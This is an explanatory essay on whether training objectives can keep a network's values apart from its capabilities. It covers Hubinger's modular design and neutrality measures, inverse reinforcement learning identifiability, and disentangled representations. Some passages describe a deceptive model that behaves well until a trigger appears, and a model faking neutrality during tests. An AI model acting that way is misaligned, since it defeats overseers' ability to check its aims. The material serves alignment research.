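# Can Training Objectives Separate Value Representations from Capability Representations?

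## What would it mean to keep values and capabilities apart in a network?

An artificial agent's values, or goals, are what its choices aim at. Its capabilities are the knowledge and skills that would help it whatever its goals were. Decision theory has long treated the two separately. *General agents contain world models* (2025) summarises Leonard Savage's theorem that an agent whose choices obey certain axioms of rationality behaves as if it were maximising a utility function (a score for how good each outcome is) using a world model (its beliefs about which actions lead to which outcomes). The theorem is only about behaviour, so it would hold even if nothing inside the agent corresponded to a utility function or a world model.

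Researchers can inspect neural networks, the systems behind most current AI, in a way they could not inspect Savage's agents. So one can ask whether training could produce a network that keeps its aims in one identifiable part and its knowledge and abilities in another. AI safety researchers care because such a network would let a developer check or change its aims without first understanding everything it can do.

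### Networks and how they learn

A neural network turns an input, such as a map of a maze, into an output, such as a step to the left, through many rounds of simple arithmetic, mostly multiplication and addition. The numbers it multiplies by are its weights. A large network has billions of them, and after training they stay the same for every input. Between input and output, the network computes a list of numbers at each layer, and each list is a representation of the input. Each number in a list is the activity of one unit, or neuron.

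Developers specify a training objective, which scores the network's output, and an automatic procedure adjusts the weights to improve that score, as *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) explains. The procedure uses the gradient, which gives, for each weight, the rate at which the objective would change if that weight increased slightly. Training moves each weight a little in the direction that improves the objective, then repeats this step many times. The gradient covers every weight that contributed to the output, so what the network learns about aims and what it learns about walls can end up in the same weights. Nothing in the ordinary procedure discourages this.

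Researchers have two basic tools for looking inside a trained network. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some fact, such as the position of a wall, from the network's representation. Ablation means removing or zeroing part of the network to see what that part was needed for. The part can be a set of neurons or a subspace, which is a set of directions in the representation that researchers can read or remove together.

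### The apple and the coin

Suppose an agent moves one square at a time through a seven-by-seven grid with some walls, an apple in one square and a coin in another. It knows where the walls are and can find the shortest way around them. These are capabilities, because the agent would need them just as much to reach the coin as to reach the apple. The agent goes to the apple when it could have gone to the coin, and that preference is a value.

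A real agent's behaviour often fits several pairings of a planner with a goal, so it can be hard to separate its values from its capabilities. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, gave OpenAI's language model GPT-OSS-20B a text map of a grid and told it to walk to a goal square. In one version, the map also contained a key that opened nothing. The model picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. The key may have been one of the model's goals, or the model may have wrongly predicted that the key would be useful. The researchers suspect an association learned in training, since keys in games usually mean progress, but that would fit either explanation.

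The term "value function" can mislead here. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error, the designer writes a reward function, which *AI Safety 101* describes as defining the goal and giving a number for how good or bad the current state of the world is. The value function is the expected future reward from a state or action. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching an apple, and each step of walking shrinks the reward's worth by a tenth. Three steps away, the value function is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73. If a wall lengthens the walk to five steps, it falls to about 0.59, although the agent's preference for apples hasn't changed. Removing the wall and cutting the reward to 0.81 also gives about 0.59. The value function isn't a value, because it combines how much the agent stands to gain with how far it has to go. It isn't a capability either, because a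 table of such numbers for apples is little use to an agent whose goal is to collect coins.

We can't tell what an agent values from the reward that trained it. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger stressed that the loss function, which is the training objective in a form where lower is better, differs from the objective a model learns to follow internally. If the apple were in the top right corner of every training grid, rewarding apples might well produce an agent that heads for that corner. If the apple were then moved, the agent would still navigate skillfully, but to the corner instead of the apple.

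### Hubinger's proposal

In 2019, Hubinger proposed taking the learned model apart. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, which came out of his research at OpenAI, describes how a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims could behave well until its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a huge number that nobody had managed to factor. Testers can't build the input that would expose such a model without factoring the number themselves, but somebody may publish the factors after the model is in use. Assurance would therefore have to come from examining the model's internals.

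He conjectured that the most competitive models will run a coherent optimisation process. If so, we should be able to divide such a model into a world model, an optimisation procedure that picks actions, and an objective that the procedure serves. An overseer would then need to verify good aims only in the objective. The world model and the optimisation procedure would need a weaker check for value-neutrality, meaning that they do not favour some objectives over others. For the agent in the grid, the inspector would find "apple" in the objective and would not need to follow the route-finding in detail, beyond checking that it does not favour apples regardless of the objective.

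Hubinger proposed combining three measures to get such a model. Designers would give the network a separate piece for each component, inspectors would verify that the entire world model is in its own piece, and training would reward the network for being easy to inspect. As a fallback in case the conjecture is false, he described a purely predictive model with no objective, whose knowledge people would use to make their own decisions.

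### Measuring neutrality

What would it take to show that an optimisation procedure is neutral? Hubinger offered a formula in *Impact measurement and value-neutrality verification*. Let Y be a set of objectives, and let f be a procedure that takes an objective y and returns a policy f(y), a rule for acting in every situation. Write V_y for the expected future utility of a policy by the standard of y, and "no-op" for a policy that does nothing. Then

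neutrality(f, Y) = the standard deviation, over all y in Y, of V_y(f(y)) − V_y(no-op).

The difference measures how much having f available advances each objective. With two objectives, apple and coin, if the procedure gains 5 for each, the standard deviation is 0 and the procedure is perfectly neutral. If it gains 9 for the apple and 1 for the coin, each gain is 4 away from the average of 5, so the standard deviation is 4. Higher numbers mean less neutrality, despite the measure's name. Hubinger adapted the formula from Attainable Utility Preservation, which measures an AI system's impact with an average instead of a standard deviation, and that average would be 5 in both cases.

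Hubinger meant this as a starting point, and the discussion under the post raised problems with it. One commenter noted that some objectives are beyond any optimiser. A procedure that gains 10 for paperclips and 0 for perpetual motion machines scores 5, a poor result, although it has done all that physics allows for both. Rescaling the gains might help, but the commenter did not know how to do it. Another worry was that a deceptive model could make itself look neutral during testing. The reply was that the measure applies to the algorithm inside the model, not to its outputs, although a model that plans far enough ahead might still cheat. Hubinger listed two practical obstacles. The calculation requires the expected results of a whole policy under conditions of use that nobody can sample in advance, and it requires a set Y that includes everything people care about. A low score also doesn't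 show competence, because a procedure that stands still whatever the objective gains nothing on any of them and scores a perfect 0.

In December 2020, Hubinger tried to account for the unequal difficulty of objectives in *Operationalizing compatibility with strategy stealing* by replacing raw gains with optimisation power. This measure ranks all possible courses of action by how well they serve an objective. If the model does as well as a random pick from the best eighth, its power is −log₂(1/8), or 3 bits. Hard and easy objectives can then be compared fairly, and a neutral training procedure yields models with about the same number of bits for every objective. The definition still leaves out perpetual motion, because it requires each narrower slice of the ranking to do strictly better than the last, and every action serves that objective equally badly.

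The same post argues that neutrality matters even in an obedient system. Suppose an AI system does whatever Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, tells it to, but is far better at making Google money than at leaving the world in a good state. Competition may push him to give it more and more resources for making money, so his other values lose out even though the system never disobeys him.

Both formulas assume a procedure that can take different objectives. A commenter on the 2019 post doubted this and did not expect optimisation to separate cleanly from objectives. Another suspected that the supposedly neutral part would be incomplete for other values, because a system attends to what it values. An agent that has only ever wanted apples, for example, may never have learned to recognise a coin. Hubinger replied that he had in mind something as generic as using a world model to predict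 which action will produce the most value, then taking that action. He accepted that some procedures suit some values better, and named one to avoid, "train an RL agent and then use that", because it might favour simple proxies over the real goal. His reply establishes that one can write down a nearly neutral procedure, but not that training would find it.

Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, thought a trained network would not keep its values and capabilities apart. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (August 2019), he described trained agents as collections of heuristics that happened to correlate with reward. He expected even an advanced system that optimised internally to be a mishmash of these heuristics, which nobody could break down into "here are the objectives, and here is the intelligence", any more than one can do that with a person. If Shah is right, an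 inspector looking for the objective would find pieces of it throughout the network, mixed in with the skills used to pursue it.

### Information, cause and location

A network could keep the agent's preference apart from its knowledge of the grid in three senses. The separation could be in what an observer can read from each part of the network, in what changes when someone alters a part, or in which weights the network uses for preference and which for knowledge. Evidence for one kind of separation can be poor evidence for the others.

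Separation by information means that a probe can read the preference from the value part and nowhere else, and that the value part carries no facts about the grid. Any such extra information is leakage. It is hard to show that the preference can't be read elsewhere, because a probe that finds nothing may be too weak. When Arghal and colleagues probed their language model for the contents of 11-by-11 grids, a linear probe labelled 39.1% of the squares correctly and a small two-layer network labelled 75.7%, from the same representations. A probe may also find something other than a preference. Theirs picked out the region of the goal square well, but the square's position was in the prompt. That position is a fact about the map, which the model would need whether it was trying to reach the square or avoid it.

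A representation can contain information without driving behaviour from there. The same researchers ran preliminary patching experiments, in which they overwrote part of the model's internal state with the state from a grid where the agent or the goal was elsewhere. Patching single layers at the place where the probes read the positions did not change the model's moves, though it should have if the model was using the positions from there. The moves changed only when the researchers patched all layers at once, at either the tokens (units of text) describing the grid or the token just before the answer.

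Separation by cause is the stronger claim, but it too can mislead. If we zero the neurons that recognise apples, the agent will stop walking to apples, even though it has lost only the ability to recognise them. Neuroscientists guard against some such mistakes with double dissociation, where damage to part A harms only function A and damage to part B harms only function B. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) apply the same standard to artificial networks. They object to the common shortcut of concluding that functions are not separate if no neurons respond to only one of them.

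A network can represent a preference and a fact about the world separately even when every neuron responds to both, so examining neurons one at a time can miss the separation. Let p be +1 if the agent prefers the apple and −1 if it prefers the coin, and let w be +1 if a wall blocks the left-hand path and −1 if one blocks the right. In a two-neuron example, neuron 1 computes p + w and neuron 2 computes p − w, so deleting either neuron loses information about both the preference and the wall. But adding the two outputs gives 2p, and subtracting the second from the first gives 2w. The preference and the wall therefore each have their own direction in the representation, and one can erase either without changing the other.

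The weights in this example are still mixed. Neuron 1 needs incoming weights for both the preference and the wall, and its outgoing weights carry both together. Someone who wanted to freeze the agent's preference during further training, or to deploy its map-reading without its preference for apples, could not do so by freezing or removing a set of neurons. That would require separation by location, in which different weights hold the value and the capability. Hubinger's design requires this kind of separation because it gives the objective its own part of the model.

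### The swap test

Replacing the part of the network that supposedly holds the value with a part for a different goal, while leaving everything else alone, tests the separation more directly than reading or deleting that part. If the separation is real, the agent should pursue the new goal as skilfully as it pursued the old one. An agent that used to reach the apple by a shortest path in 95 grids out of 100 should now reach the coin by a shortest path in about 95. If it still goes to the apple, the preference was somewhere else. If it heads for the coin but runs into walls, then either the old part also handled some of the navigation, or the rest of the network had adapted to apples.

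A network can pass the test without keeping values and capabilities apart. If the entire network counts as the "value part", replacing it with a network trained to fetch coins will produce an agent that fetches coins well. The replacement must therefore contain no skills of its own. One way to check this is to put the same coin part into an agent that learned a different maze, where any routes stored in the part would be useless.

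In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed much the same operation as a way to make AI systems safe. The idea is to find the network's internal concept of what people want from it, find the general-purpose search process it uses to plan, and make that concept the search's target. He acknowledged that this assumes the network contains such a search and has a usable concept of the target. Choosing the right target would remain a separate problem.

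Critics in the comments focused on the search, arguing that its shortcuts can depend on the goal. One gave the example of Stockfish, a chess program that combines search with shortcuts for judging which moves are likely to win. If its goal were instead to maximise the largest number of pawns it ever has, those shortcuts would stop helping, and its tables of solved endgames would have to be recomputed. Defenders answered that many shortcuts depend on the environment and help with any goal in it. In a maze, for instance, the straight-line distance between any two points, ignoring walls, gives a rough estimate of the walking distance. The agent in the grid could have learned either kind of shortcut. Straight-line distance would still help if the goal changed from the apple to the coin, but a memorised turn at the second gap in the wall would not. Which kind the agent learned depends largely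 on how many goals it had in training, since with only one, as a critic remarked, there is little to stop training from building in shortcuts that serve that goal alone.

Some networks, called goal-conditioned agents, receive their goal as an input. *General agents contain world models* cites several that pursue new goals, written in temporal logic, without further training. Language models take instructions in a similar way. Shah, by then at Google DeepMind, agreed in later comments that one can easily retarget near-future systems by changing the prompt, though he still seriously doubted that the first transformative AI systems would contain an explicitly represented goal. These positions are compatible because a new prompt changes the task but not the model's disposition to follow prompts, which is itself something its choices aim at.

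For a network without such a slot, *Looking for goal representations in an RL agent* divides the job into finding the parts that direct the search and changing their contents so that the agent pursues a different goal. *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* reports a preliminary attempt on a small agent in an open-ended toy world. The experimenter found no goal-directed reasoning that could be redirected, but did find reflexes tied to particular goals and could partly redirect those. This result is closer to Shah's mishmash than to Hubinger's separate pieces, though one small agent is weak evidence about large ones, and its training had not tried to keep values and capabilities apart.

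## Can behaviour alone show where capabilities end and values begin?

The language model that picked up useless keys may have had a goal of collecting keys, or may have wrongly predicted that it would need them. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that watching an agent for longer cannot in general settle which kind of explanation is right, even if the observer already knows what the agent would do in every possible situation.

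Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) describe an agent with three objects. The policy π gives the agent's action in each situation, and it is all the observer sees. The reward function R gives each action in each situation a number from −1 to 1. It represents the agent's own values, not a score that a designer set. The planner p takes a reward function and returns a policy. It represents the agent's capabilities together with its biases and mistakes. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the observed behaviour if p(R) = π.

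### Three accounts of the same walk

Suppose the agent in the grid always walks to the coin by a shortest path. It might want coins and plan well. It might hate coins but have a planner that always picks the worst plan by the agent's standards. Or it might want nothing and have a reflex that fixes the next step for every square of every map. All three explanations predict the same steps, so moving the coin or adding walls can't distinguish them. This makes the problem harder than goal misgeneralisation, where moving the apple can reveal that the agent learned to head for the corner.

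For any policy π, there is a planner p that returns π whatever reward function it receives. Then p(R) = π for every reward function R, so every reward function is compatible with every policy. The coin-hater comes from negating both the planner and the reward function. For any planner p, the negated planner −p responds to R as p would respond to −R. Then (−p)(−R) = p(R), so the behaviour is unchanged. Armstrong and Mindermann also describe an agent that wants every step for its own sake. Its reward function gives 1 to whatever move the agent makes and 0 to all others, and its planner chooses the move with the largest immediate reward.

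These accounts do make different predictions about what would happen if someone replaced the reward function and left the planner alone. Given a reward for apples, the coin-lover would walk to the apple, the coin-hater would try to avoid apples, and the agent with the reflex would carry on to the coin. The accounts also imply different ways to help the agent: bringing it coins, taking them away or doing neither. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem from Everitt and colleagues to show how badly a helper could do. For any policy the helper follows, there is some reward function under which its loss is at least half the largest possible loss, and behaviour cannot rule out that reward function.

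### Why the simplest account need not be the right one

The usual scientific preference for simpler explanations does little to rule out the coin-hater or the reflex, although both look contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object. Suppose the simplest compatible pair of planner and reward function takes a program of 1,000 bits. Applying the planner to the reward function yields the policy, which might take another 20 bits. Making a planner that returns this policy whatever the reward, and adding a reward of zero everywhere, might take 10 more. The reflex account then needs at most 1,030 bits, 30 more than the simplest compatible pair. The account in which the agent wants every step for its own sake is nearly minimal for the same reason. Negating both halves of a pair takes only a few bits, so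 the coin-hater is about as simple as the coin-lover.

The program for the "reflex" may contain all the route-finding of an agent that wants the coin, including the coin as the destination. The computation can stay the same even though the observer now counts the preference as part of the planner.

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, with qualitative support, that simplicity favours the wrong account of people. A sensible description of a person has to specify how far they fall short of rationality in each situation, such as how much an irrelevant number shifts what they will pay, and why it shifts the price of chocolate more than that of wine. Judgements about what counts as irrational also vary between cultures, and even within one person. The part of the argument that they prove requires a programming language in which the conversions above are short, and one could design a language that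 encodes the right answer in a single symbol. For an agent that simply plans well and wants coins, the sensible account may be as short as the degenerate ones, in which case simplicity would favour neither.

Armstrong and Mindermann considered measuring simplicity by running time as well as length, but the reflex takes no longer to run than the policy itself. They also considered requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex. That excludes the extreme accounts, but not a mixed account in which the agent acts by reflex in some situations and wants each step for its own sake in the rest.

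### Normative assumptions

People infer each other's wishes all the time, and they often agree on what those wishes are. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share beliefs about which wishes are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that these beliefs did not come from observation. They call these beliefs normative assumptions. For the agent in the grid, assuming that an agent usually wants what it reliably reaches would be enough to rule out the coin-hater.

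Researchers often assume noisy rationality, where an agent may take any action but the probability of each action grows exponentially with its value. This assumption is too strong for people, who make the same mistakes repeatedly. A weaker version starts with a noisily rational planner and lets it adapt to a person's biases. When someone manipulates a person, for example by drugging them, the person's changed behaviour fits two descriptions equally well. The drug may have overridden their wishes, as most of us would say, or it may have given them new wishes that they pursue rationally. Choosing between these descriptions requires a judgement about what the person really wants, which we can't make from their actions alone.

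### When the planner is known

Inverse reinforcement learning is the task of inferring a reward function from behaviour. Most researchers in this field assume that they know the planner, for example that the agent always acts optimally. Some ambiguity remains, but they can say exactly how much.

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. As Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the result, a reward R for each square fits the policy if and only if, for every action a,

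(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

P_π gives the probabilities of moving between squares under the agent's policy, P_a gives them if the agent always took action a, and I is the identity matrix. The discount factor γ is the fraction of its worth that a reward keeps with each step of delay. The expression (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the value function, so the condition requires the agent's own move to lead to squares worth at least as much, on average, as any other move would, and a reward of zero everywhere always satisfies it.

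Amin and Singh separated harmless ambiguity about an agent's reward from ambiguity that experiments can remove. Rewards of (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) for four squares differ only in their units and starting point, so they lead to the same behaviour everywhere. Other rewards lead to the same behaviour in one maze but different behaviour in another. If the agent is optimal and not indifferent to everything, an experimenter who can design the environments needs only a small number of them, growing logarithmically, to recover the reward up to units and starting point.

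Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, studied a planner that deliberately varies its choices, much as a noisily rational agent does. Such an agent reveals more than a perfect optimiser, because the probabilities show how much better one move is than another. Even so, one can choose any value function v and find exactly one reward function that produces both it and the observed policy:

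f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ × (the average of v over the next squares).

Here f(s, a) is the reward for action a in square s, and λ sets how much the agent varies its choices. In a grid with 40 open squares and four moves, the reward function consists of 160 numbers. The policy supplies only three independent numbers per square, because the four probabilities must add up to 1. That gives 120 numbers in total, which leaves 40 degrees of freedom in the reward function, one for each square.

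This freedom allows rewards that cancel out. Suppose an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 gets 0.9 for entering a certain square and loses 1 for leaving it on the next step. On entry, the later loss counts as 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, so the visit is worth nothing and the agent behaves as if neither reward existed. With a discount factor of 0.5, the loss would count as only 0.5, so the agent would gain 0.4 from the visit and have a reason to take a detour through the square. Observing behaviour under a second discount rate can therefore expose the cancellation. Cao and colleagues proved that observing behaviour under the same reward with two discount rates, or in two sufficiently different environments, generally determines the reward up to a constant. The exact condition is that no non-trivial cancellation works in both settings.

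In their setting, reward depends only on the square and the action. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, let reward also depend on where the action leads, and found more ambiguity. Suppose a step on a slippery floor lands on square A or B with equal chance. A reward of 10 for A and 0 for B has the same average as a reward of 5 for each, so the agent behaves identically. On a dry floor, where the agent could choose its landing square, the two rewards would produce different behaviour. Skalse and colleagues proved that a reward function can fit everything seen in one environment and still assign any average reward to actions whose consequences differ in a new one. They also found that combining data from several environments could reduce the ambiguity.

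All these results depend on a correct model of the planner. Skalse and Abate (2024) argue in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that no model of a human planner will ever be entirely right. For example, most work assumes that people discount the future at a constant rate, but behavioural studies suggest that they don't. Skalse and Abate cite experiments in which a wrong model led to large errors in the inferred reward, though the errors shrank as the model improved. Without any assumption about the planner, extra environments and discount rates no longer help, because a reflex can include a separate rule for each.

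### Beliefs and desires

Decision theory has an older form of the same problem. An agent's beliefs are part of its knowledge, and so of its capabilities, while its utilities express its values. *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* (Baccelli, 2019) explains why Savage's theorem does not recover both from the agent's choices, although it appears to.

Suppose two agents choose between bets on the weather, and both maximise expected utility, which means multiplying each utility by its probability. The first agent gives rain and dry weather a probability of 0.5 each, and a particular prize has utility 1 for it in either case. The second gives rain a probability of 0.25 and dry weather 0.75, and the same prize has utility 2 for it in the rain and 2/3 in dry weather. The first agent gets 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 in both cases, and the second gets 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 for rain and 0.75 × 2/3 = 0.5 for dry weather.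 If the second agent's utilities for all other prizes are also twice the first agent's in the rain and two thirds of the first agent's in dry weather, the two agents will agree about every bet.

The trick works for any probabilities that give each state some chance. If p(s) is the original probability of a state and q(s) the new one, multiplying the utilities in that state by p(s)/q(s) leaves every product of probability and utility unchanged. Savage's probabilities are unique only if we assume that a prize is worth the same in every state, and Baccelli stresses that choices cannot test that assumption.

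Several decision theorists have held that choices can separate the two only if the agent can influence which state occurs. For example, if both agents were due to receive the prize whatever the weather, the first would not care whether it rained, but the second would pay to make rain more likely. Baccelli argues that influence is not strictly necessary, because some models other than expected utility are less exposed to the problem. Others would ask the agent what it believes, and so no longer rely on choices alone. The inverse reinforcement learning results above avoid the difficulty by assuming that the agent knows how its environment works.

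### The Jeffrey-Bolker transformation

Belief and desire can mix in another way if the agent's own actions have probabilities. In the decision theory of Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker, every event has a probability and a desirability, including the agent's taking a certain path. Schwarz explains in *A note on the scaling of desirability* that if A and B cannot both happen, the desirability of "A or B" is the average of their desirabilities, weighted by their probabilities.

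Abram Demski's *Probability is Real, and Value is Complex* represents this geometrically, an idea Demski credits to Scott Garrabrant. Each event is an arrow with two coordinates, its probability P and its probability times its desirability, Q. Combining two mutually exclusive events means adding their arrows, and an event's desirability is the slope of its arrow, Q/P. Rotating or skewing the whole picture, without reflecting it, changes the probabilities and desirabilities but not which events the agent prefers.

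In Demski's example, a traveller can go left or right. In Left World, the left path leads to a golden city (desirability 1) and the right path to bandits (−1). In Right World, the left path leads to a swamp (−0.5) and the right path to a pleasant village (0.5). All four combinations are equally probable. Demski rotates the picture by 30 degrees, but a skew gives easier numbers. Multiply each probability by 1 minus half the desirability, then divide each desirability by the same factor:

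| Event | Probability before | Desirability before | Probability after | Desirability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left path, Left World | 0.25 | 1 | 0.125 | 2 |
| Right path, Left World | 0.25 | −1 | 0.375 | −0.67 |
| Left path, Right World | 0.25 | −0.5 | 0.3125 | −0.4 |
| Right path, Right World | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.1875 | 0.67 |
| Left path overall | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.4375 | 0.29 |
| Right path overall | 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.5625 | −0.22 |

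The traveller goes left in both cases and ranks all the events in the same order. But in the first case the traveller thinks the golden city is as likely as the bandits, while in the second the traveller thinks it is a third as likely as the bandits and likes it twice as much as in the first.

Readers of the post objected that the new beliefs are odd. Before the change, the traveller's choice of path was independent of which world it was in. Afterwards, Left World is twice as likely as Right World if the traveller goes right, and less likely if it goes left. Requiring the choice and the world to be independent would rule this out, but that is a further assumption about what a sensible traveller believes. Demski agreed that the correlation was weird, but thought that axioms like Savage's, which exclude the transformation, were cheating. The freedom to make such changes is also limited because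 probabilities must not become negative, and it disappears if some events are arbitrarily good and others arbitrarily bad. Demski's own reservation was that the framework requires preferences between any two events, including ones the agent could never bring about.

### What this means for training

A developer who scores only a network's outputs is in the same position as the observer. Suppose the developer builds the grid agent from two networks, a "value part" that assigns rewards and a "planner part" that turns them into moves, and trains them together on whether the agent reaches the coin. Training could produce the intended split, but it could also produce a planner part that has the goal of reaching the coin built in and whose moves don't depend on the value part. Or the value part could work out the whole route and give the next step the highest score, leaving the planner part to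 pick the largest number. The first of these unintended results matches the reflex, and the second matches the agent that wants every step for its own sake.

If these networks make the same moves on every map, any objective that depends only on moves gives them the same score, however much data the developer collects. Which of them training produces must then depend on the architecture, the starting weights, the training procedure, or an extra term in the objective that scores the network's internals. Similarly, in learning without labels, one can often rotate the learned factors without making them fit the data any worse.

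Armstrong and Mindermann's second result means that a developer can't rely on a general preference for simplicity to find the good split. It doesn't show that training will find a bad one, because they measured program length, and neural network training may have different biases. Scoring the agent on different goals adds information if the developer sets the goal in the value part each time, since a planner part that ignored the goal would then fail. But in that case the developer, rather than training, has supplied the value.

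### Looking inside the network

Developers can inspect a network's internals as well as its behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann consider this reply in an appendix about a poker player called Alice. She has a very strong hand, which Bob can beat only if he holds the two remaining tens. Bob has been playing very confidently, and Alice calls. She may want his money and be judging the odds from the cards. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and be taking his confidence as a sign that he has the tens.

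We can't tell which from her call, but we might be able to from her algorithm. In one version, it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if the chance is above a half. In the other, it estimates the chance from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below a half. Anyone who read the code could tell the two apart, but only if the variable named as her chance of winning represents that. Philosophers ask how internal symbols get their meaning, and call this the symbol grounding problem. The problem is harder for a neural network because its neurons have no names.

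Examining a network's internals can still settle some cases that behaviour leaves open. A network that compares several routes before it moves computes different things from one that looks up a stored move, and ablation can reveal the difference. Other cases depend partly on how we label the internals. Suppose a neuron outputs +1 for the coin, and its outgoing weights steer the agent towards whatever gets a high number. If we flip the signs of both the output and those weights, the network behaves the same, but now looks as if it dislikes coins and seeks out what it dislikes. We can choose between the two descriptions by adopting the convention that planners pursue high scores, which is a normative assumption but a very harmless one.

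Belief and desire remain hard to separate even when researchers can edit the network. Suppose a researcher changes one part of the network and the agent now walks to the apple. The agent may now want apples, or it may mistake the apple for a coin. A probe for how the network identifies the object could distinguish these cases if it reads the same information that the planner uses. The patching experiments on the grid-walking language model suggested that this condition can fail.

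## Can training without labels pull separate factors apart?

Machine learning researchers have long tried to disentangle the representations that networks learn from images by adding a term to the training objective that scores the representation. They assume that a few underlying factors generate the data, and they want each factor to have its own part of the representation, so that changing one factor changes only that part. *Disentangled Representation Learning* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of Shapes3D, a collection of computer-drawn scenes that differ in six ways: object size, object shape, object colour, wall colour, floor colour and viewing angle. A disentangled representation of these scenes would have a separate number for each factor.

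Labels would make it easier to separate factors, but nobody can label a network's values without already having a way to find them. A method that needed only unlabelled data would avoid that problem. The experiments below use factors such as wall colour and viewing angle, so they are evidence about values only by analogy, but the theorems apply whatever the factors stand for.

### The β-VAE

The standard attempt is the β-VAE, which Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017) introduced in *β-VAE* as a way to discover independent factors in raw images with no supervision. It is a variant of the variational autoencoder (VAE), which consists of two networks trained together. The encoder turns an image x into a short list of numbers z, and the decoder rebuilds the image from that list. For each number, the encoder gives a mean and a spread, and the decoder receives a random draw from the corresponding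 bell curve. Training maximises the average over the data of

E[log p(x|z)] − β × KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)).

The expectation measures reconstruction, and is high when the decoder gives the original image a high probability. In the penalty, q(z|x) stands for the encoder's bell curves and p(z) for a fixed target called the prior, usually a set of independent bell curves with mean 0 and variance 1. The KL divergence measures how far q is from p. If the encoder gives one of the numbers in z a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 whatever the image, that number adds nothing to the divergence, but it also carries no information about the image. A mean of 2 with a standard deviation of 0.1 is much more informative, but adds about 3.8. The multiplier β sets how heavily the divergence counts, and β = 1 gives the ordinary VAE.

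Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020), in *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, split the average penalty into two parts:

average KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)) = I(x; z) + KL(q(z) ‖ p(z)).

I(x; z) is the amount of information the representation carries about the image, so raising β narrows a bottleneck. *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (2018) argued that a network with little capacity will mostly encode whichever factor helps reconstruction most, and proposed widening the bottleneck gradually so that the network learns one factor at a time. The other part compares the distribution of z over the whole data set with the prior. Since the prior's dimensions are independent, this part pushes the representation's dimensions to be independent too.

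A larger β also makes reconstruction worse, so someone has to choose its value. Higgins and colleagues suggested doing this with weakly labelled data or by looking at the results. Either way, someone who already knows what the factors should look like helps select them.

### Rotating the factors

Suppose a researcher has recordings of many agents in the grid with the apple and the coin. The agents differ in how strongly they want the coin, z₁, and in how well they plan, z₂. Across agents, z₁ and z₂ are independent, and each is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The researcher wants to recover both from the recordings alone.

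Now define two other quantities:

u = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and v = (z₁ − z₂)/√2.

This is a 45-degree rotation combined with a reflection. Each new quantity has variance (1 + 1)/2 = 1, and their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0. For jointly normal quantities, zero covariance means independence, so u and v have the same distribution as z₁ and z₂. An agent with z₁ = 1.4 and z₂ = 0.2 has u ≈ 1.13 and v ≈ 0.85. The sum of squares determines how probable a pair is, and it is 2 for both pairs.

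A decoder that starts from u and v can recover the original factors by computing (u + v)/√2 and (u − v)/√2, and then produce the same recordings with the same probabilities. Both pairs therefore fit the data equally well, but the difference matters for editing the agent. Lowering u by 1 to try to weaken the agent's desire for the coin would lower both z₁ and z₂ by about 0.71, so the agent would also plan worse.

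Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that this problem is general. For any two or more independent factors with a probability density, there are infinitely many one-to-one transformations f that leave the factors' joint distribution unchanged, with

∂fᵢ/∂zⱼ ≠ 0 for every i and j, almost everywhere.

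Every new factor then depends on every old one. A representation that disentangles the old factors must entangle the new ones, and no sample of the data can show which set is true. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues stress in *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) that even infinite data would not help.

The proof also covers factors that don't follow a bell curve. If the two factors were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the agents would fill a square, and rotating it by 45 degrees would produce a diamond, making the change visible. Locatello and colleagues avoid this by converting each factor to a bell curve, rotating, and converting back. For example, an agent at 0.84 and 0.5 has bell-curve scores of about 1 and 0. Rotating by 45 degrees turns these into 0.71 and 0.71, which convert back to about 0.76 and 0.76. The agents still fill the square evenly,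 but each new value depends on both original factors.

### The older result about independent components

Statisticians knew about this problem long before neural networks made it pressing. Independent component analysis (ICA) tries to recover several hidden signals from observed mixtures of them. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, explain that if the mixing is linear, this is possible when the signals are independent and don't follow bell curves. A sum of independent signals is usually closer to a bell curve than the signals themselves, so one can recover the signals, up to their order, scale and sign, by searching for the combinations of the mixtures that look least like bell curves.

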